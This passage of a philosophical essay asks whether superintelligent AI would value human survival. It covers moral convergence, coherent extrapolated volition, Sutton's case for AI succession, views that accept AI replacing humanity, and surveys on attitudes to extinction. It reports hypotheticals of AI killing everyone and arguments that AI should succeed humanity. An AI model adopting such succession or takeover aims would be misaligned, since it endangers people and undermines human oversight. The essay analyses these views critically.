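The Oxford University Press essay makes a similar point about machines without conscious goals or values. Such a machine might be extremely good at changing the world to fit its aims, yet not share in any convergence that Kant's argument establishes.

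People often accept a moral conclusion without acting on it. Someone can be sincerely convinced that eating meat is wrong and then order a steak. Some philosophers insist that a person who really believes this must feel at least slightly reluctant, but slight reluctance is not enough to stop them from ordering the steak. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the point to machines much more intelligent than we are. They note that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on moral insights, and add that we can't be sure a machine would act on those insights even if it reached them.

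Lacking the diner's appetite for steak would not give a machine a motive to do better than the diner. The machine that calculates pi has no motive to be kind, even though nothing tempts it to be cruel.

Developers could try to supply the motive by making "do what is right" the machine's final goal. It would then have a reason to find out what is right, just as a machine built to make paperclips has a reason to learn about steel. The developers would have given it this goal, but they would be relying on its reasoning to work out what morality requires, and they might not like its conclusions.

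### What moral agents would want for humanity

Suppose that reasoning does lead all minds to one morality, and that it moves them to act. Whether humanity survives would then depend on which morality it is. The table compares three futures, with invented figures for the total happiness and suffering in each:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Kills people against their will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues for a very long time | 1,000 | 100 | No |
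| Everyone freely decides not to have children | 50 | 5 | No |
| Machines painlessly kill everyone and create happier machine minds | 5,000 | 20 | Yes |

Three moral views lead to different choices here, and none of them requires humanity to continue. An impartial maximiser of welfare, who wants the highest total of happiness minus suffering, would choose the machines, which score 4,980 against 900 for a long human future. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering would choose the future without children. A rights theorist, who thinks we must never violate people's rights for the sake of a better result, would forbid the killing but allow either of the other futures, since nobody has a duty to have children.

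These verdicts also depend on the facts. If machine minds could not feel anything, the maximiser would want humanity to continue. Someone who wants to minimise suffering might agree, if people were likely to reduce wild animals' suffering and nobody would after we were gone.

Other moral views support human survival directly. We might value humanity as we value an old language, so that replacing it with something better would still be a loss. Parfit himself thought it enormously important to avoid extinction. But a Kantian machine might not care whether the rational beings of the distant future are human, because Kant held that rational nature is what matters morally, and intelligent machines could have that too. It would have to respect the people who exist, but it would not have to care whether they have descendants.

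Someone who relies on moral convergence to protect humanity therefore needs three things to be true: that machines would learn the moral truth, that it would motivate them to follow it, and that it requires human survival. Someone who is 80% confident of each, given the ones before, should be only about 51% confident of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Different minds might also converge only partly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a machine that shares every human value except the love of novelty, so it makes everyone repeat the same "best" day for ever. Another machine might want to preserve humanity but edit it first, just as people who love nature might remove parasites from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people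 will flourish only if machines care about human flourishing in particular.

The argument is strong for flourishing but weaker for survival. People still exist in the world of the repeated day and in several other futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A machine that shared some of our values might keep humanity going in a form that few of us would choose, as Lovelock's cyborgs might keep people in a garden.

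### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition tries to avoid these problems by basing the machine's goal on what people would want after reflection. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues from philosophy, psychology and neuroscience that human values are too complex to write down, so it recommends basing machine ethics on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

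The 2004 proposal describes a process that an AI would carry out, roughly as follows:

1. Start with what people want now.
2. Work out what each person would want if they knew more, as Fred would want the box that holds the diamond.
3. Work out what they would want if they thought faster, so that they could follow arguments they don't have time for now.
4. Adjust for the kind of person they wish they were. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes would count as someone who doesn't want one.
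5. Let these improved people influence each other, as if they had "grown up farther together".
6. Compare the results, and act only where they agree strongly enough.

When people's wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer the world towards a narrow future than towards a broad one, and less agreement to block an action than to take it. Suppose that after the first five steps nearly everyone wants to prevent an engineered plague, a slight majority wants to settle other planets, and people are evenly split over whether to merge with machines. The AI would prevent the plague and leave people to decide the other two questions for themselves, despite the slight majority for settling other planets.

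In *Aligned to whom?*, a more recent summary also on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when people disagree about the foundations of morality, the AI should look for higher-level principles that they share. For example, a monk and a hedonist may never agree on how to live, but both might accept a rule that lets each community decide for itself. The AI would try to solve only enough human problems to make a catastrophe unlikely.

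Yudkowsky and Soares recommend including every living human. They think this is the obvious choice for people who disagree about much else, though they don't claim it is ideal. Animals and future generations would count only to the extent that living people care about them, or would after reflection.

An AI built this way would share humanity's goals by design, whatever goals it might have reached through its own reasoning. It would protect humanity if people's improved wishes favoured human survival strongly enough, but the procedure doesn't assume that they would. If nearly everyone came to want happier machines to replace us, the AI would help make that happen.

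### The order of reflection

One objection is that the outcome may depend on where the reflection starts and the order in which it proceeds. Suppose that Hana considers two claims:

- It is never bad to leave a happy person uncreated, because there is nobody who misses out.
- It would be terrible if humanity ended because everyone freely decided not to have children.

Both claims may seem right, but they are hard to accept together. Suppose Hana rejects any claim that conflicts with one she has already accepted. If she starts with the claim about creating people, she will decide that a childless end to humanity would not be so bad. If she starts with the claim about humanity ending, she will decide that leaving happy people uncreated can be bad. She has the same facts and takes the same care either way, but only the second starting point leads her to want humanity to continue.

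In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) worry that small differences in the premises or definitions of a long abstract argument can lead to very different conclusions, and that errors and wishful thinking are harder to notice in a long chain of reasoning.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI could address this by extrapolating Hana's wishes in many different orders and treating any disagreement between the results as a sign that she has no settled wish. This would stop it from imposing a result that depended on the order it happened to use. But if most of our deeper views depended on the order, the AI would have little to act on.

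Human survival might do better than most goals in this test. Half of Hana's paths lead her to want humanity to continue, and the other half leave her mostly indifferent, so on balance she favours it. She also has a reason to keep humanity going while she decides, because extinction is irreversible. This reason weakens if some paths lead her to think humanity's survival would be bad, as someone who only wants to minimise suffering might.

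A harder problem is that the result of reflection may depend on where it starts. Many people in 1700 accepted slavery and expected most of humanity to go to hell. If their extrapolated wishes matched ours, that would be strong evidence of convergence, but if they did not, the AI's goal would depend on the century in which people built it. A machine that started with paperclips as its only goal could also reflect for a thousand years, remove every inconsistency and still want only paperclips.

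### Keeping survival apart from disputes about values

In *Aligned to whom?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we don't need to settle any of this to agree on survival. They think the urgent question is whether to rush to build superintelligence, not what to do with it if we could build it safely, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal would kill everyone. They think people who disagree completely about religion and morality can still agree to ban it, and they advise against packaging humanity's survival with anything else.

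They apply this advice to their own proposal too. They think debates about extrapolated volition are mostly a distraction for now, and warn that discussing how to use a superintelligence encourages countries to see it as a prize.

This is sensible as political advice, because a treaty that also required its members to agree about God would have no members. But how far it is possible to separate survival from other values depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose that Ivan is seriously ill and cares only about his own survival. Without superintelligence, he has a 10% chance of recovering. With it, he has a 60% chance, provided that it doesn't kill everyone. His healthy daughter Julia has a 99% chance of surviving the next few years if nobody builds it, and the same chance if somebody builds it and it proves harmless:

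| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Ivan's chance of survival with it | Julia's chance of survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | about 50% |
| 5% | 57% | 94% |

If the chance of disaster is 95%, Ivan and Julia are both better off with a ban. At 50% or 5%, Ivan would rather take the risk and Julia would not. Ivan prefers a ban only if the chance is above about 83%. Their goals are of the same type, but whether they lead to the same policy depends on the chance of disaster, which experts dispute.

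Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the chance of everyone dying is very high, and if so, Ivan and Julia should agree. People who share that estimate can set most other disagreements aside, but people who put the risk at 5% can't, because for them a ban means weighing Ivan's life against a small chance that everyone dies.

### The quilt instead of the telescope

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, object to expecting convergence. They think much work on AI alignment rests on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

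Leibo and colleagues compare rational convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians once hoped to derive that axiom from the others, but found they could replace it and get other consistent geometries. Leibo and colleagues suspect that we can also drop rational convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety. The comparison shows at most that assuming convergence is optional. They accept that whether minds really converge is an empirical question.

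Their evidence is that deep disagreements often persist when people get more education, information and time to think. Moral philosophers are a good test, since they have had plenty of all three. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, but they disagreed about what those truths are, with support split at roughly a third for each of the three main families of moral theory.

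Parfit thought that people had only recently begun to study ethics independently of religion, so it was too early to say whether they would agree. Disagreement after a few generations of work could still be followed by agreement after a million years. But the disagreement so far is a reason not to rely on agreement in the next few decades, when people may have to decide what powerful machines will do.

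Leibo and colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours rather than seeing something true and deep more clearly. In their view, a society holds together mostly through its means of managing disagreement, such as courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Members of a parliament, for example, can pass laws together without having the same values. They think we should ask how we can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. They recommend AI systems that fit the context they are used in, can be adapted by different communities, keep learning from feedback, and are governed by many overlapping authorities.

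They apply this argument to human survival itself. "Prevent human extinction" is easy to agree with as a slogan, but anyone who turns it into a plan has to decide which aspects of human life are essential and whose idea of a good future to follow. They add that many cultures put sacred values above survival. Even people who agree on a plan may hesitate to act before others do, or leave the burden to others once it starts.

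This counts against the idea that survival is a neutral goal everyone could adopt. But survival has a special place in their approach, because people have to be alive to live together. Even a community that puts its god above its own survival can have a reason to oppose the extinction of everyone else, since this would destroy every other community and every court that might settle its disputes.

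Critics may object that this is relativism. Leibo and colleagues reply that although norms differ between communities, we can still study rigorously which methods of resolving conflict work. Their position on facts is less clear. They say that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as other norms, and reject the assumption that people will converge even on factual questions, but they also accept that better information may resolve some disagreements. They need this concession because whether an asteroid will hit Earth doesn't depend on anyone's norms, and a society that cannot agree on the answer may be destroyed before it can manage the disagreement.

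The approach of Leibo and colleagues faces a more serious problem if one machine becomes so powerful that it can ignore courts and compromises. They recognise this danger and want institutions strong enough to stop any one part of society from dominating the rest. But those institutions would have to be in place before such a machine existed. If they failed, people's safety would depend on the machine's goals, which is the problem the search for the right goal was meant to solve.

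### Sutton's defence of many goals

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award in 2025, goes further and doubts that machines should have to share our goals at all. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, by Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and asked who should have the authority to define them. He thinks people and machines with different goals could live together, as people with different goals already do. In his view, a self-driving car should go where we tell it, but we might come to treat some other machines as citizens instead of tools.

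Sutton contrasts this "decentralized cooperation", in which agents pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, with centralised control. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* draws a parallel between the politics of AI and the politics of people. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a 2025 conference in Edmonton that the arguments for controlling machines and for controlling people are "eerily similar" and that fear drives both. He also admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

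Minds can benefit from cooperating without sharing goals. A baker and a customer don't need the same idea of a good life to exchange bread for money. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or 100 loaves, while a person can make one chip or two loaves. To make a loaf, the machine gives up one chip, while the person gives up only half a chip. If the person trades the machine a loaf for three quarters of a chip, both of them gain.

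But the gains from trade don't guarantee that the weaker party will survive. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People would be in a stronger position than horses as long as they owned land and other resources that machines had to pay for. If machines could take these things without paying, people could not rely on their skills to survive.

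Sutton's own predictions make this worry worse. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025, he argued that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that could arrange things otherwise.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
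4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

His first reason is close to the conclusion that humanity is not a group agent. His fourth reason is hard to reconcile with relying on cooperation, because a party that keeps gaining power has less and less need to offer others good terms.

Competition among machines might restrain the most powerful ones. Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), observes that when one species or strategy becomes too common, others that exploit its weaknesses do better. He compares this to rivals banding together against anyone who is taking over. Such coalitions could stop one machine from ruling the world, but it is less clear that they would protect people, since a coalition of machines might not need us as members. More than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct, although no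 single species ever took over.

An agreement might last longer if machines could bind themselves to it. Bostrom points out that an agent might have a reason to change its own final goals so that others can trust it. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners check the change. A machine that needed people's help today could then promise not to harm them later, and would keep the promise even after it stopped needing them. This would be a kind of convergence through bargaining instead of reasoning. But people would have to insist on the change while they still had something to offer, and they would need a reliable way to check a machine's goals, which they don't have yet.

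Patel accepted Sutton's four reasons but not his optimism. He said we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human, so calling machines our offspring doesn't settle whether we should welcome them. Sutton asked whether there are universal values we could teach them. Patel didn't think so, but replied that parents who disagree about true morality still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. If this works for machines, training could give them some important human values, even if they would never have reached those values by reasoning alone.

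Sutton agreed that we should try to pass on good general principles, and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". A rights theorist would say much the same. If machines respected this condition, nobody would have to accept being replaced, and people who wanted descendants could keep having them. But if most people refused, the condition would conflict with Sutton's view that succession is inevitable.

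Critics have asked whether Sutton hopes for human extinction. He denies it. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises his views, but treats him as mistaken about the danger of extinction rather than in favour of it. His position is closer to indifference about which kind of being eventually runs the world. He told Patel that whether to see intelligent machines as part of humanity is our choice, and described their arrival as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. If machines count as humanity, "humanity survives" could be true in a world without any people. Some people accept such a replacement, but it is not what most of us mean by human survival.

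## What surveys show about human values and human extinction

To find out whether people today want humanity to survive, researchers have to ask them rather than rely on arguments about what an ideal mind would want. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans, and 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, answers averaged 6.0 for how strongly they felt about preventing it and 5.7 for whether they had a moral obligation to do so.

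These answers don't show respondents' motives. Extinction would presumably kill everyone alive, and someone could think it terrible for that reason alone, without caring whether there are any people in the year 3000.

### Disliking extinction and valuing a long future

Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment that separates the two motives. Schubert and colleagues adapted it and asked people to rank three outcomes:

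- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people rank no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Schubert explained in a talk, *Psychology of existential risk* (2018), that Parfit himself thought the step from 80% dead to extinction was much worse because it destroys the whole human future. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with Parfit find extinction "uniquely bad".

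Suppose there are 8 billion people. The step to 80% dead kills 6.4 billion of them, and the step from there to extinction kills the other 1.6 billion. If only these deaths count, the step to 80% is four times as bad. But extinction also prevents every later life, and Bostrom's conservative estimate is that the future could contain 10¹⁶ of them. If we give each future life a weight *w* compared with a present one, extinction is uniquely bad when

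1.6 billion + *w* × 10¹⁶ > 6.4 billion

This holds whenever *w* exceeds about one two-millionth. People who choose the step to 80% must therefore give future lives almost no weight, expect far fewer of them than Bostrom does, or not be thinking about them.

To find out which, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British people and 855 Americans to five versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In a fourth, the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. They also gave the plain version and the happy-future version to 196 students at Oxford University. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely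 bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share, so many people in the plain version had probably not been thinking about the future. But the reminder may also have changed what people believed. Someone who thinks civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people could reasonably conclude that extinction would not be much worse. Asking people to "remember to consider" the long-term consequences also hints at the answer the researchers have in mind.

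The happy future made the biggest difference. In the first survey, too, people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. This suggests that most people value a good future for humanity, not just a long one. If so, human survival is at least partly an instrumental goal for them, because humanity has to survive to have a good future.

In the sterility version, extinction would kill no one, yet most people still thought the step to 80% was worse, presumably because they were thinking of the billions who would want children and be unable to have them. The American result for this version was not clearly different from the result for the plain version.

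Schubert and colleagues compared the two steps only for participants who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. In the plain version, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the students gave some other ranking. The table therefore omits anyone who thought extinction would be better than surviving a catastrophe.

People who work on preventing extinction or regard it as the most important cause gave very different answers. In a small sample that Schubert and colleagues recruited through a newsletter and social media groups, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version. They may want the same thing as the general public, for humanity to survive, but for a reason most of the public doesn't think of without prompting.

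### Extinction compared with other problems

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years:

| | United States, 2022 | China, 2023 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69% | 70% | 66% |
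| Neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| Good | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Number of people | 185 | 143 | 251 |

The answers are strikingly similar for two such different countries. But the samples are small, and Coleman and colleagues recruited them online and had to exclude 59 of 202 Chinese respondents for failing an attention check. If the figures are roughly right, a large majority opposes extinction within a century, but about a quarter of people don't seem to mind either way. A shared goal in the plainest sense would require nearly everyone to be opposed.

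People also disagree about how much extinction matters compared with other problems. In the 2024 survey, preventing it ranked sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Answers varied more for extinction than for any other issue.

Yet 63% of the Americans in the 2022 survey agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Coleman and colleagues also asked them how likely extinction was, and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%, and 71% of people put the actual risk below the level they said would deserve top priority. Since 63% and 71% add up to 134%, at least a third of the sample must have agreed that reducing the risk should be the top priority while also rating extinction as too unlikely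 to deserve it.

One explanation is that people agree with a grand statement when they don't have to weigh it against anything else. Another is that they find probabilities confusing. Coleman and colleagues tested whether clearer thinking would change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be a top priority. This lowered the median probability that participants then required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked preventing extinction no higher against healthcare or education.

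In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

These results suggest that a little reflection is unlikely to turn a dislike of extinction into a leading aim. However, people can have good reasons to put healthcare first. Nearly all of the Americans in the 2022 survey thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a person might believe that and still think the next billion dollars would do more good in hospitals.

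### What people think others want

Some researchers ask about future generations instead of extinction. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) report that most people care more about those alive now, and that this preference grows stronger the more distant the generation. But about 25% of Americans score highly on a questionnaire that measures concern for both near and distant generations. Syropoulos (2025) says in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries* that brief exercises can broaden people's concern. So the minority may not be fixed in size, although a change in questionnaire answers might not last or affect what people do.

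Americans also seem to underestimate how much their compatriots care about the future. In a project that The Conversation (2026) describes, researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in two groups. One group said how many future generations society and elected officials should keep in mind, and how far into the future people deserve moral concern. The other guessed what the average American would say. The guesses were too low, as indicated by the title of the resulting paper, *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026).

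This matters for the more demanding sense of a shared goal, in which everyone has the goal and knows that the others have it too. Even if most people want to protect later generations, they may not vote or pay for it if they think few others want the same.

Polls about AI mostly measure what people fear, not what they want. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue. The phrase "don't care" overstates this finding, because voters could name only two issues, and some may have thought the danger was far off or that politicians couldn't do anything about it.

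The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers build it without proper safeguards. The phrase "significant harm" could mean much less than extinction. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI.

### Moral values across cultures

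If people everywhere had similar moral values, they might be expected to want similar things for humanity. The best evidence of agreement comes from the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. In 2019 they published a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to farmers. They looked for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

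- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

Of the 962 judgments, 961 were that the behaviour was good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others.

This is strong evidence that people widely approve of these kinds of cooperation, though most of the records are by outside observers and don't show how many members of a society agreed. But societies that agree people should help their group can still have conflicting goals, as Francis and Charles did when each wanted to rule Milan. Each society values loyalty to itself, and warriors on opposite sides can both admire courage while trying to kill each other. The study therefore mostly found same-type goals. It didn't cover any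 duty to humanity as a whole or to people who will live thousands of years from now.

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, found that people agreed on some questions and differed on others. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed, for example two pedestrians or three passengers. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

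The countries fell into three broad clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, the preference for saving the young was weaker. In the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, the preference for humans over pets was weaker but still present. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, educated men, so they don't represent their countries. Their answers suggest that people value human lives, but each choice concerned a few individuals, and nobody had to decide how much to sacrifice for future generations.

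The World Values Survey has better samples. Since 1981 its researchers have interviewed people in about 100 countries, and in most countries they choose respondents to represent the adult population. One of the two main scales they use to compare cultures runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values. "Survival" here means giving priority to economic and physical security, so a country can score near the survival end even if its people don't care about the survival of humanity.

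In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the survey to study how values changed in 76 countries over four decades. They found that values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. This counts against the idea that more education and contact will soon lead everyone to the same values. But the survey has no question about human extinction, and people who disagree about divorce or obedience might still agree about extinction.

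### What governments declare and what they pay for

Governments have sometimes declared aims for humanity as a whole. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, said that present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Declaration on Future Generations, in which member states promised to safeguard the needs and interests of people who do not yet exist. Neither declaration is legally binding or specifies how much people today should give up for future generations, so governments commit to very little by agreeing.

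Asking about spending is a better test of how much people value preventing extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of the world's income is spent on reducing the risk of extinction, the median guess was 2%. The median answer for what it should be was 11%. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so 2% would be more than $2 trillion, and 11% would be more than the world spends on health.

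Actual spending is clearly far below 2%, though nobody has an exact figure, partly because measures against ordinary epidemics also help against worse ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, nearly two million times that budget.

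Governments maintain armies to ensure the survival of their own states, and some states protect themselves with nuclear weapons that endanger everyone. But governments sometimes fund work to protect everyone. NASA spent over $300 million on a mission to test a method that could one day protect the whole planet. In 2022, the mission crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

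Low spending doesn't prove that people don't care. Suppose a project would cost $10 billion and bring $100 billion in benefits, shared equally among the world's people. A country with 4% of the world's population would gain only $4 billion, so it would lose money by paying for the project alone. Every country could be in this position even if all of them would happily pay their share. The low spending does show that the declarations haven't yet led to an institution that can make countries pay.

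### People who think humanity should die out

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. This is a form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. His main argument rests on a difference between pain and pleasure:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Absence of pain is good |
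| Pleasure | Good | Absence of pleasure is not bad |

Benatar thinks that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. On this view, people who never exist avoid something bad and lose nothing, so even a very happy life is worse than never existing if it contains any pain. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and that it would be better if humanity died out.

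Critics object that Benatar has no good reason to treat the absence of pleasure differently from the absence of pain. If the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody misses it, then the absence of pain should not be good, because nobody feels the relief. A life with much more pleasure than pain could then be better than no life. Benatar replies that the difference explains why people commonly think it is wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Another possible explanation is that we have stronger duties to avoid harm than to provide benefits.

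Benatar doesn't want anyone to be killed. He holds that a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, so an antinatalist can consistently want to stay alive and want humanity to end.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement reaches the same conclusion for the sake of other species. The American environmentalist Les Knight founded it in 1991, with the motto "May we live long and die out". Its supporters choose not to have children because they believe human survival conflicts with their goal, the recovery of Earth's living systems.

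Antinatalism is probably rare, but Coleman and colleagues found that 6% to 9% of people thought human extinction within a century would be good, so it is not literally true that everyone wants humanity to survive. These people might have been thinking of suffering, the environment or an afterlife.

### People who would accept replacement by AI

Others want something to survive, but don't think it has to be human. The best-known statement of this view comes from an argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. According to a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that machines would then destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans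 over digital forms of life. Page reportedly also dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). These accounts are second-hand, so we should be careful about attributing a detailed position to Page.

The word "specieist" would be fair if Musk thought a machine's suffering mattered less just because it was a machine. But people can object to machines killing them without thinking that, just as they can object to people killing machines. Winning a competition for resources also doesn't make the winner better in any way that matters morally, since a virus that killed everyone would have won too.

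Sutton predicts that AI will succeed us, and Jacobin quotes him as saying that "we should not resist succession". In an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he said it would be OK "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". Given that condition, he could still oppose extinction if the machines would do nothing better with the universe.

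Daniel Faggella organises events on what sort of AI should succeed us. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he said in a speech in New York that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. Guillaume Verdon helped found "effective accelerationism", a movement to develop technology as fast as possible, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

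Critics think such views are dangerously common in the industry. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who believe we should bring about as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution (openparliament.ca).

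Both are opponents describing other people's motives. In replies to *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post recommending Hendrycks's essay, readers objected that the essay misrepresents effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. One said the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. Another complained that Hendrycks rejects impartial utilitarianism because he dislikes its conclusions, adding that slave owners would have disliked them too.

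There is, however, a utilitarian case for replacing humanity with AI. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human extinction by AI would not necessarily destroy all future moral value, because machines that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian would still count the deaths of billions of people as a terrible loss, but perhaps a small one compared with everything a machine civilisation could achieve.

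Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably not create anything valuable. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want a universe full of flourishing minds. They say they care about minds of every kind and hope that humanity will someday build greater ones. But they think someone who loves strange and diverse forms of life should be horrified by the prospect of an AI turning galaxies into elaborate puppet shows with no audience.

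Suppose that a long human future would be worth 1,000 units of well-being, a civilisation of happy machines 5,000, and a civilisation of machines without feelings nothing. Ignoring the harm of the transition, a utilitarian would prefer replacing humanity with machines only if the chance that the machines would be happy was above 20%. Two utilitarians who put that chance at 50% and 1% would reach opposite conclusions, even though they want the same thing. A person who values humanity for its own sake might reject replacement at any probability.

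Even among people who argue about AI in public, few seem to accept human extinction outright. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. It found that optimists and pessimists on that question disagree mainly about what will happen and about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

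This evidence comes from one podcast, and speakers often don't state their values. Across the whole collection, the language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is desirable, so they may have credited some guests with conventional values that those guests don't hold. A small minority could also matter more than its size suggests, because a few executives and researchers have far more say over what AI companies build than the billions of people who dislike extinction.

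## What tests of AI models' preferences show

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about what it wants, and can repeat the same question many times, so answers are easy to collect but harder to interpret. In this research, a model "prefers" one option to another if it chooses that option more often, whether or not it feels anything about either.

### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

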